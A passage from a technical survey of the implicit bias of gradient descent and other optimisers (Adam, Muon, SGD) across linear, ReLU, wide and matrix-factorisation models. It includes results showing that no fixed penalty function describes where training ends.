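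A network with two hidden ReLU units and two positive examples, at $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$, shows the problem. Suppose both output weights start at 1 and the units' input weights start at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The unit at $(0,-1)$ outputs zero on both examples, so it receives no gradient and never changes. The other unit grows along $(0,1)$ and classifies both examples alone, and the idle unit's share of the weights shrinks to zero in the limit. Reaching margin 1 this way takes $\tfrac12\|w\|^2 = 1$, whereas pointing one unit at each example would take only 0.63. Giving the idle unit a little weight in the direction of $(3,1)$ already lets the total norm fall while keeping the margin at 1, so gradient flow has converged to a direction that isn't even a local optimum.

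Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, used a counterexample of this kind and proved that the failure occurs with positive probability from a random start in two-layer fully connected ReLU networks. They also showed that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum, and that two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every training example. That condition is strong, and the guarantee fails for networks with shared weights, such as convolutional ones.

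So for linear classifiers, long training gives a penalty in the strict sense, because the penalty does not depend on the data and one can compute $\hat w$ without training. For ReLU networks, it gives a condition that the final direction must satisfy, and many directions may satisfy it. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends convergence to a stationary point beyond exactly homogeneous networks, so the result applies more widely but is no stronger.

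### A different optimiser, a different margin

The Euclidean norm in these results comes from gradient descent. Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, divides each coordinate of an averaged gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, so all the weights move at similar speeds. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that for linear logistic regression, with step sizes that decay slowly enough, Adam converges to the classifier with the largest $\ell_\infty$-margin, which minimises the largest absolute coefficient, $\max_i |w_i|$, instead of $\|w\|$. With the single example $(1,2)$ and label $+1$, the direction of the weights converges to that of $(1,2)$ under gradient descent and $(1,1)$ under Adam.

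The result leaves out the small constant that implementations add to Adam's denominator for numerical stability. Once the gradients fall far below that constant, Adam's updates become proportional to the averaged gradient. This presumably explains why earlier work found that some adaptive methods share the bias of gradient descent. In principle, both results can apply to the same training run at different times.

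With Adam, unlike gradient descent, using minibatches also changes which solution training converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. For general data, the paper analyses a proxy algorithm that maximises the margin in a norm determined by the dataset through a fixed-point equation. Signum, which uses only the sign of each coordinate of the averaged gradient, still maximises the $\ell_\infty$-margin at every batch size.

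Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and orthogonalises the averaged gradient by setting all its nonzero singular values to 1. The corresponding margin uses the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) gives explicit rates of margin maximisation for this family of methods, but only for linear models on separable data. In practice Muon orthogonalises only approximately. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) attributes the spectral margin result for exact orthogonalisation to the 2025 work and examines when Muon's bias shifts from the spectral norm to the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of the matrix entries, so it is the one that gradient descent minimises.

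For deep networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general criterion that applies to any optimiser. If the loss goes to zero, the limiting direction of the weights has a positive margin, and the weights line up with the negative gradient in the sense appropriate to the norm, then that direction is a stationary point of the margin problem for that norm. This guarantee has the same weakness as the one for gradient descent. Using a margin formula for a modern network therefore requires knowing the optimiser and, for Adam, the batch size.

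### Great width and the neural tangent kernel

Training a very wide network can be much simpler than training a narrow one. When many hidden units share the work, each weight only has to move a little to fit the data. As Jin and Montúfar recount below, Jacot and colleagues (2018) and Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that under suitable scaling the network then stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights,

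$$f(x;w) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)^\top (w - w_0),$$

where $f_0$ is the function that the untrained network computes. This is ordinary linear regression with $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$ in place of the input $x$, so gradient descent with the square loss again finds the exact fit nearest to $w_0$. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x;w_0)^\top\, \nabla_w f(x';w_0).$$

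Let $X$ stand for the training inputs and $y$ for their labels. The nearest-solution formula for linear regression then becomes

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The formula predicts the trained network's output on any input, without training. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is the same for every random initialization, and the only remaining randomness is in $f_0$, a draw from a Gaussian process. No other result for nonlinear networks describes where training ends as completely.

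The kernel also determines the order in which the network learns. Let $r$ be the vector of prediction errors on the $n$ training examples. Gradient flow gives $dr/dt = -\frac1n K(X,X)\, r$, so the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays like $e^{-\lambda t/n}$. Suppose there are two similar inputs and

$$K(X,X) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue for errors that are equal on the two inputs is 1.9, and the eigenvalue for errors of opposite sign is 0.1. If $f_0 = 0$, the network fits the labels $(1,1)$ nineteen times faster than $(1,-1)$. A function that changes sharply between similar inputs takes longer to learn, and if training stops early, the network may not have learned it.

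### Curvature as a penalty

The kernel formula is exact but tells a reader little about what the learned function looks like. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, translated it into a penalty on functions. For a network with one input and a single hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units, they proved that full-batch gradient descent with small steps ends within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the function $g$ that fits the data and minimises

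$$\int \frac{1}{\zeta(x)}\,\big(g''(x) - f_0''(x)\big)^2\,dx, \qquad \zeta(x) = \int |W|^3\, p(W, -Wx)\,dW .$$

Here $p(W,B)$ is the joint density from which each hidden unit draws its initial input weight $W$ and bias $B$. A ReLU unit bends the function at the point $x = -B/W$. The weight $\zeta(x)$ is large where many units with large input weights bend initially, and the penalty on the trained function's curvature is smaller there. The theorem requires first subtracting a suitable straight line from the labels, because a curvature penalty is zero for straight lines.

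Different initialisations give different explicit penalties. If $W$ and $B$ are independent standard normal draws, $\zeta(x) = 2/\big(\pi(1+x^2)^2\big)$, so the penalty on curvature is 25 times as large at $x = 2$ as at $x = 0$. With uniform draws over wide enough ranges, $\zeta$ is constant over the data and the change from $f_0$ is a natural cubic spline, the classical smooth curve through a set of points. The spline through $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ has height 0.6875 at $x = 0.5$, compared with 0.5 for straight lines joining the points.

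Jin and Montúfar also approximate the path of training. After $t$ steps, the network is close to the function that minimises the sum of the squared errors and the same curvature penalty, with the penalty weighted in proportion to $1/t$. This explains the frequency bias of wide networks, their tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. A sine wave of frequency $\omega$ has squared curvature proportional to $\omega^4$. With constant $\zeta$ and densely sampled data, the time needed to fit it to a given accuracy is also proportional to $\omega^4$, so doubling the frequency multiplies the training time by sixteen.

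With several inputs the penalty is harder to interpret, but for one initialisation Jin and Montúfar solved the problem completely. If the input weights start uniformly distributed on a sphere and the biases uniformly over a wide enough interval,

$$f(x) - f_0(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j \|x - x_j\|^3 + u^\top x + v,$$

again after an adjustment of the labels by a linear function. One finds $\lambda$, $u$ and $v$ by solving a set of linear equations.

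A serious drawback of this limit is that the network's features don't change during training. These features are the vectors $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$, which the network combines to make a prediction. They depend on the architecture and the random start, and the data only determine how the network combines them. The diagonal networks of the last section behave this way when $\alpha$ is large, and they then lose their preference for sparse solutions. If real networks generalise well partly because they learn useful features, the kernel formula omits that part of the explanation.

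### Great width with moving features

A different scaling lets the features move. In the mean-field limit the output is an average over hidden units,

$$h(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(x,\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ collects the input weights, bias and output weight of unit $i$. Each unit has so little influence on the average that its own parameters must move a substantial distance to fit the data. Since the order of the units is irrelevant, one can describe the network by the distribution $\rho$ of the $\theta_i$. As $N$ grows, this distribution follows a deterministic partial differential equation, in which every unit moves downhill on a potential that all the units create together.

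With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and added Gaussian noise of temperature $1/\beta$, Mei and colleagues (2018) showed that for smooth, bounded units the distribution settles down to a unique $\rho^*$ satisfying

$$\rho^*(\theta) \propto e^{-\beta\Psi(\theta;\rho^*)}, \qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \big(h(x_j;\rho) - y_j\big)\,\sigma(x_j,\theta) + \frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

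$\rho^*$ appears on both sides of this equation, so the equation does not give it in closed form. Evaluating the right-hand side requires the errors of the trained network, which are part of what we want to find.

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove without solving the equation that the learned function becomes piecewise linear as the added noise goes to zero, with finitely many pieces that meet at hyperplanes. In the same limit, the infinitely many hidden units line up along finitely many directions, which they call effective width collapse. There are at most $2P - 1$ directions, where $P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. No two directions give a hidden unit the same pattern of positive, negative and zero inputs across the training examples.

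The bound depends only on the arrangement of the inputs, but it quickly becomes very large. For ten points in general position in the plane it is 91. For 100 points in ten dimensions it is about 35 trillion, far more than the width of any real network. In the paper's experiment with 1,000 hidden units and two inputs, the units gathered along a small number of directions, so the collapse seems to happen even where the bound is loose.

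The exact locations of the bends are known only in very small cases. With two training inputs $x_1 = -x_2$ and equal labels, the function can bend only where $x_1^\top x = \pm 1$, and if $\|x_1\| < 1$ it doesn't bend at all. For inputs at $\pm 2$ on a line, it can bend only at $\pm 0.5$, away from both data points.

The theorem's setting differs considerably from plain SGD. It includes weight decay, which is an explicit penalty, and takes the width, the training time and the inverse temperature to infinity in that order. It also replaces ReLU with a bounded version and then removes the bound. Liang and colleagues don't know whether the final limit exists, so their results describe any limit that a sequence of such networks approaches. The collapse of the directions requires a further assumption about how the sequence approaches its limit.

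In the kernel limit, Jin and Montúfar's one-input network learns a smooth cubic spline when its initialization is uniform. The mean-field network has the same architecture but learns a piecewise linear function. The setups differ in weight decay and noise as well as in scaling, so feature learning may not explain the whole difference. But the two results show that very wide ReLU networks don't share a single inductive bias that one formula could describe.

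For classification, the mean-field limit can also strengthen the margin results. Liang and colleagues cite a theorem of Chizat and Bach (2020) that if the parameters of an infinitely wide two-layer network converge in direction, the limit maximises a margin measured by a norm on functions. The theorem has to assume this convergence.

### Many inputs and a few overlaps

Physicists have long studied learning with two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights and labels random inputs, and the student trains on those labels. In one-pass SGD, each step uses a fresh example. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) made part of this work rigorous for inputs with many components.

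Let the inputs have $d$ independent standard normal components, and let the student have $p$ hidden units with input weights $w_i$, while the teacher has $p^*$ units with weights $w^*_m$. The student depends on an input only through the numbers $\lambda_i = w_i^\top x/\sqrt d$, and the teacher only through $\mu_m = w_m^{*\top} x/\sqrt d$. For random $x$ these are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps

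$$Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i^\top w_k}{d}, \qquad R_{im} = \frac{w_i^\top w^*_m}{d}, \qquad T_{ml} = \frac{w_m^{*\top} w^*_l}{d} .$$

The expected error on a new input is therefore a function of the overlaps and the output weights. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) uses the same reduction. A single SGD step changes each overlap by an amount of order $1/d$, so over $d$ steps the randomness averages out. Let $e$ be the label minus the student's output, $g$ the activation function, $v_i$ the student's output weights, and $\alpha$ the number of examples divided by $d$. Then

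$$\frac{dR_{im}}{d\alpha} = \eta v_i \big\langle e\, g'(\lambda_i)\,\mu_m\big\rangle,$$

$$\frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha} = \eta v_i\big\langle e\, g'(\lambda_i)\lambda_k\big\rangle + \eta v_k\big\langle e\, g'(\lambda_k)\lambda_i\big\rangle + \eta^2 v_iv_k\big\langle e^2 g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\big\rangle ,$$

with a similar equation for the output weights. The angle brackets are averages over the Gaussian variables, which depend only on the overlaps and the output weights, so the system is closed. Gradient flow would produce only the terms proportional to $\eta$. The $\eta^2$ term is the effect of finite steps and random examples, and here it is exact. Goldt and colleagues proved that for smooth, bounded activations the real overlaps stay within order $1/\sqrt d$ of the solution over any fixed range of $\alpha$. In one of their experiments, with $d = 784$ and four hidden units in each network,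 26 overlaps stand in for 3,136 trainable input weights.

With one linear unit in each network and output weights fixed at 1, the equations reduce to a single one for the expected squared error $\epsilon$ (with the usual factor of one half):

$$\frac{d\epsilon}{d\alpha} = -\eta(2-\eta)\,\epsilon + \tfrac12\eta^2\sigma^2 ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise on the labels. The error falls exponentially to $\eta\sigma^2/\big(2(2-\eta)\big)$ and stays there, and training diverges if $\eta > 2$. Smaller steps lower the final error and slow the approach to it.

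Nonlinear networks behave less simply. In students with fixed output weights, Goldt and colleagues found a long plateau during which every student unit overlaps about equally with every teacher unit. Eventually the units specialise, each aligning with one teacher unit, and the error drops. For sigmoid-shaped activations, small $\eta$ and little label noise, the final error is approximately

$$\epsilon^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(p - p^* + \frac{p^*}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

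Each surplus unit has nothing to learn from the teacher and adds a fixed amount of error by fitting label noise. With four teacher units, going from four student units to eight multiplies the final error by about 2.7. When both layers train, the error of sigmoidal networks can instead fall with width, because SGD finds solutions that average over several units. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so it would be hard to state a bias for SGD alone that covers both.

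This limit gives a differential equation, which is the weakest kind of answer, though the equation has few unknowns and no randomness. One can solve it numerically without training a network, but only after specifying the teacher, which in a real problem is what the network is supposed to learn.

The reduction to a fixed number of overlaps also requires narrow networks. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies hidden layers that grow along with the input, using fixed output weights and steps small enough for the noise of SGD to vanish. Diagonal linear networks have separate trainable weights for each of the $d$ coefficients, and in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues need a partial differential equation instead of a few ordinary ones. The equation predicts the test error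 and the average curvature of the loss throughout training, with an error that shrinks like $d^{-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. Unlike the continuous model of Pesme and colleagues, it remains accurate at large fixed step sizes, but it assumes Gaussian data and a fresh example at every step.

Sometimes the overlap equations do give an explicit endpoint. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, studied units that square their inputs. The output of such a network doesn't change if one rotates its hidden units into one another, so whenever $p > 1$ and $p \ge p^*$ there is a continuous family of students with zero error. For small steps, they show that training conserves the matrix $R\,(R^\top R)^{-1/2}$, and that the student therefore ends at

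$$R_\infty = \sqrt{\frac{p}{p^*}}\; R_0\,\big(R_0^\top R_0\big)^{-1/2},$$

where $R_0$ holds the initial overlaps. This is the perfect solution nearest to the start in Euclidean distance, the rule that holds for linear regression and fails for diagonal networks. With one teacher unit and two student units whose initial overlaps are 0.03 and 0.04, the final overlaps are about 0.85 and 1.13, in the same proportion.

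The formula is fully explicit, but every student in that family computes the teacher's function exactly, so which one training selects does not affect any prediction. One-pass training has no fixed training set to interpolate, and in this model fresh data already determine what the network does on new inputs.

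## Proofs that no fixed penalty exists

Diagonal networks, linear classifiers and very wide networks have exact penalties because some part of their training stays simple. Other networks might have penalties that nobody has found yet. But for a few small models, researchers have proved that no single penalty function, or at least no useful one, applies to every training set.

### Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm

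Matrix completion is the task of filling in a table from some of its entries. It requires an assumption about the full matrix, usually that it has low rank, meaning that only a few of its singular values are nonzero. A rank-one matrix, for example, is a table of products $p_iq_j$. Matrix factorisation represents the matrix as $W = W_2W_1$ and fits both factors to the observed entries by gradient descent, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. If the inner dimension of the factors is large enough, the product can be any matrix, so a preference for low rank has to come from training.

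In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar and colleagues proposed the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, as the penalty for this model. They conjectured that with full-size factors, small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, training converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. For diagonal matrices the nuclear norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which diagonal networks do minimise in the limit as the start approaches zero. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture in a special case. In their experiments, gradient descent also reached low nuclear norms when there were far too few observations to recover the true matrix.

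In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora and colleagues doubted that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm. They compared the nuclear norm of the solution it reached with the minimum possible. With few observed entries, gradient descent ended above the minimum, and they found a similar gap in the 2017 experiments. They suggested that training favours low rank instead. With enough observations, the lowest-rank matrix also has the smallest nuclear norm, so experiments in that regime cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations. They also conjectured that no norm could describe the bias.

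Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved this with a two-by-two matrix. Three entries are known and $z$ is missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} z & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $-1$ for every $z$, so the two singular values multiply to 1. Their sum is $\sqrt{z^2+4}$, which is smallest at $z = 0$, where both singular values equal 1. At $z = 10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1. As $z$ grows, the matrix gets closer to rank one, while all its norms, including the nuclear norm, go to infinity.

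Razin and Cohen assume that gradient flow has a balanced start, $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top$, which small random initialisations satisfy approximately. The determinant of $W$ then changes at a rate proportional to itself, so it never changes sign. A symmetric random start makes it positive with probability one half. Every exact fit has determinant $-1$, so training that starts with a positive determinant cannot reach one. The loss can still approach zero, but a positive determinant requires $w_{11}w_{22} > w_{12}w_{21}$. As the loss approaches zero, $w_{12}w_{21}$ tends to 1 and $w_{22}$ tends to 0, so the missing entry, $w_{11}$, must diverge. By the time the loss is 0.0001, it must be at least about 70 in size.

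The theorem applies to products of two or more matrices, and its conclusion holds with probability at least one half, however small the initial weights are. It doesn't quite refute the 2017 conjecture, because that conjecture only applies when training converges to a finite matrix.

### A greedy search by rank

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gave the refutation and also described what training does instead. It studies $W = UU^\top$, which has no negative eigenvalues. Near zero, gradient flow is approximately $dU/dt = QU$, where $Q$ is minus the gradient of the loss at $W = 0$. The component of $U$ along each eigenvector of $Q$ with a positive eigenvalue therefore grows exponentially, at a rate equal to that eigenvalue. If $U$ starts small enough, the fastest-growing component becomes much larger than the others while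 all of them are still close to zero.

If one observes the whole matrix, the later stages have a formula too. Suppose the target has eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and training starts from $W = \alpha I$. Each eigenvalue of $W$ then follows

$$\sigma_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i}{1 + c_i\,e^{-2\mu_i t}}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\alpha} - 1 .$$

With $\mu$ values of $4$ and $1$, and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the larger eigenvalue reaches half its final size at $t \approx 1.9$ and the smaller one at $t \approx 6.9$. Between these times, $W$ has almost exactly rank one.

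Li and colleagues give evidence that the same thing happens in general. Their algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning, starts from zero and adds a tiny rank-one piece in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It then trains at rank one until the gradient vanishes. If the result isn't a global minimum, the algorithm adds another piece and trains at rank two, and so on. Under some assumptions, gradient flow from an infinitesimal start follows the same path.

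One counterexample to the conjecture is the problem of completing a symmetric four-by-four matrix with no negative eigenvalues, given $W_{13} = 1$ and $W_{14} = W_{23} = 100$. The nuclear norm of such a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here $W_{11}+W_{44}$ and $W_{22}+W_{33}$ must each be at least 200, so the minimum is 400, which a rank-two matrix attains. The rank-one matrix $pp^\top$ with $p = (1, 100, 1, 100)$ also fits the given entries, but its nuclear norm is 20,002. The greedy search finds this rank-one matrix in its first phase and stops.

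This decisively refutes a statement about infinitesimal initial weights, but it has little bearing on practical ones. In the linear approximation, the two fastest directions in this example grow at rates of 100.5 and 99.5. For one to outgrow the other by a factor of ten, the weights would have to grow by a factor of about $10^{100}$. Li and colleagues prove that deeper factorisations depend much less on the size of the initial weights, although their proof that these match greedy search covers only the early part of training.

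Rank is not a norm, so these results do not rule out a penalty based on rank. Razin and Cohen thought that minimising rank might be the more useful interpretation, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats that view. But a greedy search may not find the lowest available rank, and even when it does, several exact fits may share that rank, so one has to run the search to learn where it ends.

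### Convex problems on which no penalty works

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) ruled out a much larger class of penalties than norms. It studies stochastic convex optimisation, in which each example contributes a convex function of the weights. SGD starts at zero, takes steps of fixed size and returns the average of the points it visits.

A penalty $r$ is admissible if its minimum is 0, it is not constant away from the origin, and it cannot drop suddenly, meaning that for any $\epsilon > 0$ it stays above $r(w) - \epsilon$ near any point $w$. The last condition excludes penalties such as one that equals 1 on a negligible set of scattered points that SGD never visits and 0 everywhere else. For every admissible penalty, one can construct a smooth convex problem on which some other point has a strictly lower penalty than the point SGD returns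 and no higher training loss.

The construction starts from the function

$$f(w) = \tfrac12 \min_{v \in A}\,(w-v)^\top \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}(w-v),$$

where $A$ is the half-line of points $(a, 1)$ with $a \ge 0$. All the points of $A$ are minimisers, and the one nearest the origin is $(0, 1)$. At the origin, however, the downhill direction is $(\tfrac12, 1)$, so the weights drift to the right as they rise. After a while the closest point of $A$ (in the skewed distance that the matrix defines) is no longer the end of the half-line, and from then on the weights move straight up. Gradient flow ends at about $(0.19, 1)$.

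A second function is half the squared distance to the whole line of points $(a,1)$, and gradient flow on it goes straight to $(0,1)$. Both endpoints minimise both functions, so a penalty that explained both runs would have to give them equal values. A strongly convex penalty, one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, would then be lower at a point between them, which is also on the line, so it cannot explain the second run. To extend the argument to all admissible penalties, Dauber and colleagues adjust the length of $A$ and rotate it, so that the penalty would have to be equal at points where it differs.

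A penalty might still work if it could depend on the distribution the examples come from, though not on the particular sample. Dauber and colleagues rule out strongly convex penalties of this kind when the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples or larger. They can't rule out other penalties of this kind, so they ask whether one would explain anything. They build a distribution in which each example moves its own few coordinates in random directions. All the resulting positions fit the data equally well, and SGD's choice among them is effectively random.

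For any penalty chosen for this distribution, with probability at least one tenth, a large set of points do as well as SGD's output on both training loss and penalty. The set is so large that on some other convex problem it would contain a point with zero training loss and a substantial expected loss. Yet a standard theorem shows that SGD learns the original problem, with an expected excess loss of at most a constant over $\sqrt T$ after $T$ examples. SGD can therefore generalise for reasons that no penalty captures. This only happens with many weights. With far more examples than weights, every point in a bounded region generalises, so the fact that SGD stays in the region is enough to explain why it generalises.

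### One ReLU neuron

Dauber and colleagues designed their loss functions to produce this problem, but Vardi and Shamir showed that it also occurs with a single neuron. They studied gradient flow on the square loss, summed over the examples, for the model $f(x;w) = \sigma(w^\top x)$.

If the activation $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, a fixed penalty does exist. Fitting an example exactly then means $w^\top x_i = \sigma^{-1}(y_i)$, which is linear in $w$, and every gradient is still a weighted sum of the inputs. The argument for linear regression therefore still applies, and if training reaches an exact fit, it is the one nearest to the starting point.

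A ReLU neuron is different because it outputs zero for every negative input. An example with label 0 therefore imposes only an inequality, $w^\top x \le 0$, and once the inequality holds strictly the example has no gradient. Vardi and Shamir use three examples:

$$x_1 = (3,-1,0),\ y_1 = 16; \qquad x_2 = (4,2,0),\ y_2 = 18; \qquad x_3 = (0,\gamma,\gamma),\ y_3 = 0 .$$

The first two examples fix $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = -1$. For any $\gamma > 0$, the third requires only that $w_3 \le 1$, so the exact fits are the points $(5,-1,s)$ with $s \le 1$. The one with the smallest norm is $(5,-1,0)$. Training starts at $w = 0$, where Vardi and Shamir set the slope of the ReLU to 1 so that the weights can move.

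At the start the combined pull of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is in the direction $(120, 20, 0)$. The second weight rises at first, although it has to end at $-1$. This makes $w^\top x_3$ positive, so the neuron gives a positive output where the label is 0, and the gradient from $x_3$ pushes $w_2$ and $w_3$ down together. When $w_2 + w_3$ falls back to zero, which for $\gamma = 1$ happens at $t \approx 0.17$, the third example switches off. Nothing else in the data acts on $w_3$, so it stays where it is, slightly below zero, while $w_1$ and $w_2$ go on to 5 and $-1$. With a larger $\gamma$ the push on $w_3$ is stronger:

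| $\gamma$ | Proven range for the final $w_3$ | Approximate norm of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 0 | 5.0990 |
| 1 | $-0.045$ to $-0.035$ | 5.0992 |
| 2 | $-0.12$ to $-0.10$ | 5.1002 |
| 5 | $-0.22$ to $-0.20$ | 5.1033 |

The training sets with $\gamma = 1$, 2 and 5 have the same exact fits, but training ends at a different point for each. If the penalty $R$ is data-independent, the data affect which points minimize it only through the set of exact fits, so $R$ must take the same, minimal value at all three endpoints. It must also take that value at $(5,-1,0)$, because training ends there for $\gamma = 0$, when every $s$ gives an exact fit.

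Vardi and Shamir use these few ties to prove that $R$ is constant everywhere except possibly at zero. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole run, and scaling the labels by a positive number scales the endpoint by the same number. The tie between $(5,-1,0)$ and roughly $(5,-1,-0.04)$ therefore holds at every scale and in every orientation, so moving any nonzero $w$ at right angles to itself by about 0.8% of its length doesn't change $R$.

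Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point by one such move each, so they have the same $R$. Small steps of this kind connect all vectors of a given length, so $R$ depends only on the length of $w$. Each sideways move also lengthens the vector slightly (doubling the length takes about 20,000 moves), so $R$ has the same value at a sequence of lengths that grows without limit. $R(w)$ is the minimum of $R$ along the half-line on which training could have ended, and that half-line contains vectors of every greater length, so $R$ never decreases as the length grows. It must therefore have the same value at the lengths in between, so it is constant. The proof works in three or more dimensions.

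### What survives with a hidden layer

Adding an output weight gives the smallest two-layer ReLU network, $f(x) = v\,\sigma(w^\top x)$. Here gradient flow does have one bias that a penalty can express. Since $\sigma'(z)\,z = \sigma(z)$ for a ReLU, $\|w\|^2$ and $v^2$ change at the same rate, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w\|^2 - v^2\right) = 0 .$$

Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of any two successive layers of a ReLU network. Vardi and Shamir credit this property, called balancedness, to Du and colleagues (2018), who proved it for deeper networks as well. If the weights start near zero, the difference stays near zero throughout training, which therefore ends with $|v| \approx \|w\|$. A penalty could then be low on balanced weights and high on all others.

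Balanced weights can represent every function that the network can, because doubling $v$ and halving $w$, for example, leaves the function unchanged. To choose among functions, a penalty would therefore have to vary within the set of balanced weights, and Vardi and Shamir show that it can't, except at zero. Unlike the theorem for a single neuron, this one depends on an assumption that they checked only by simulation. They ran gradient descent on the same three examples from ever smaller initial weights, down to $v = 10^{-5}$, and the third coordinate of $vw$ appeared to settle at a negative value for $\gamma = 5$.

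The result also constrains any single penalty meant to cover two-layer ReLU networks of every width, since such a penalty must cover the network with one hidden neuron too. It therefore can't in general be a measure of norm or sparsity, because in the one-neuron network that measure would vary among balanced weights.

### Smooth activations

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, find that the problem also occurs with smooth activations, so it does not depend on the ReLU's abrupt switch. They allow the penalty $G(\theta, \theta_0)$ to depend on the starting weights $\theta_0$ as well as the final weights $\theta$. They also distinguish a strong requirement, that training ends at the only minimiser of $G$ among the exact fits, from a weak one that permits ties. Every constant function meets the weak requirement,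 so only non-constant functions are of interest.

The ReLU proof relies on a situation called two-point overlap. Training on two different sets from the same starting point leads to two different endpoints, each of which fits both sets exactly. Under the strong requirement, $G$ would have to be lower at each endpoint than at the other, which is impossible.

The example is a sigmoid neuron with an output weight, $f(x) = a/(1+e^{-wx})$, trained on a single data point. The values of $w$ and $a$ that fit the point $x = 1$, $y = 1$ exactly form a curve, and those that fit $x = 12.307$, $y = 1.4$ form another. The curves cross at about $(w, a) = (0.08, 1.92)$ and $(0.92, 1.40)$. Training that starts from $(0.922, 2.868)$ ends at the first crossing if it uses the first point. If it uses the second point, it ends near the second crossing, because the sigmoid is already saturated there, so $w$ hardly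 moves while $a$ falls to 1.40.

This network can be compared with the single neuron of Vardi and Shamir. Without the output weight, it has a penalty, the distance from initialization, because a sigmoid is strictly increasing. Adding that one trainable weight is enough to ensure that no such penalty exists.

In a one-point overlap, several training sets take the weights from the same start to the same endpoint, but the weights arrive from different directions. Zhang and colleagues show this with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Starting from $(w, a) = (0.3, 1)$, they give each input $x$ the label that makes $(0.3, -1)$ an exact fit. Along any run, $w$ depends on $a$ only through $a^2$, so when $a$ reaches $-1$, $w$ is back at 0.3, whatever $x$ was. But the curve of exact fits passes through the endpoint at a different angle for each $x$. A smooth penalty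 must be flat at the endpoint along all these curves, so its gradient there is zero.

That is a weaker conclusion, because a penalty could be flat at one point and informative elsewhere. It still excludes every strongly convex penalty, including the squared distance from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues prove it for any positive, strictly increasing activation and extend it to two-layer networks with many neurons. Both results cover only training sets of one example, and they don't know how to treat more examples or more layers. Their general theorem on two-point overlap is limited in a different way, because it relies on an activation function designed for the proof.

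### How much the proofs rule out

All these results are about exact penalties, and an approximate one may be nearly as useful. Vardi and Shamir prove a positive result of this kind. For any activation that never decreases, including the ReLU, gradient flow on a single neuron never moves away from any exact fit $w^*$. If it converges to an exact fit $w_\infty$, then $\|w_\infty - w^*\| \le \|w_0 - w^*\|$, and the triangle inequality gives

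$$\|w_\infty - w_0\| \le 2\,\|w^* - w_0\| .$$

From a zero start, training thus reaches a norm at most twice the minimum. When some ReLU neuron of small norm fits the data, this is enough for standard guarantees of good performance on new inputs. In the three-point dataset the excess is far below the bound, less than 0.1% even for $\gamma = 5$. The predictions differ more noticeably on some inputs. On the new input $(0,0,-1)$, the minimum-norm neuron outputs 0 and the trained one outputs about 0.21. This dataset is not a good reason to abandon the minimum norm as a rule of thumb, but the proof that $R$ is constant requires only that the difference isn't zero.

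It is much less clear whether a good approximation exists for larger networks. No guarantee like the factor of two follows for deep ReLU networks, and Razin and Cohen's matrix example shows that the norm can exceed the minimum by any factor even in a linear network.

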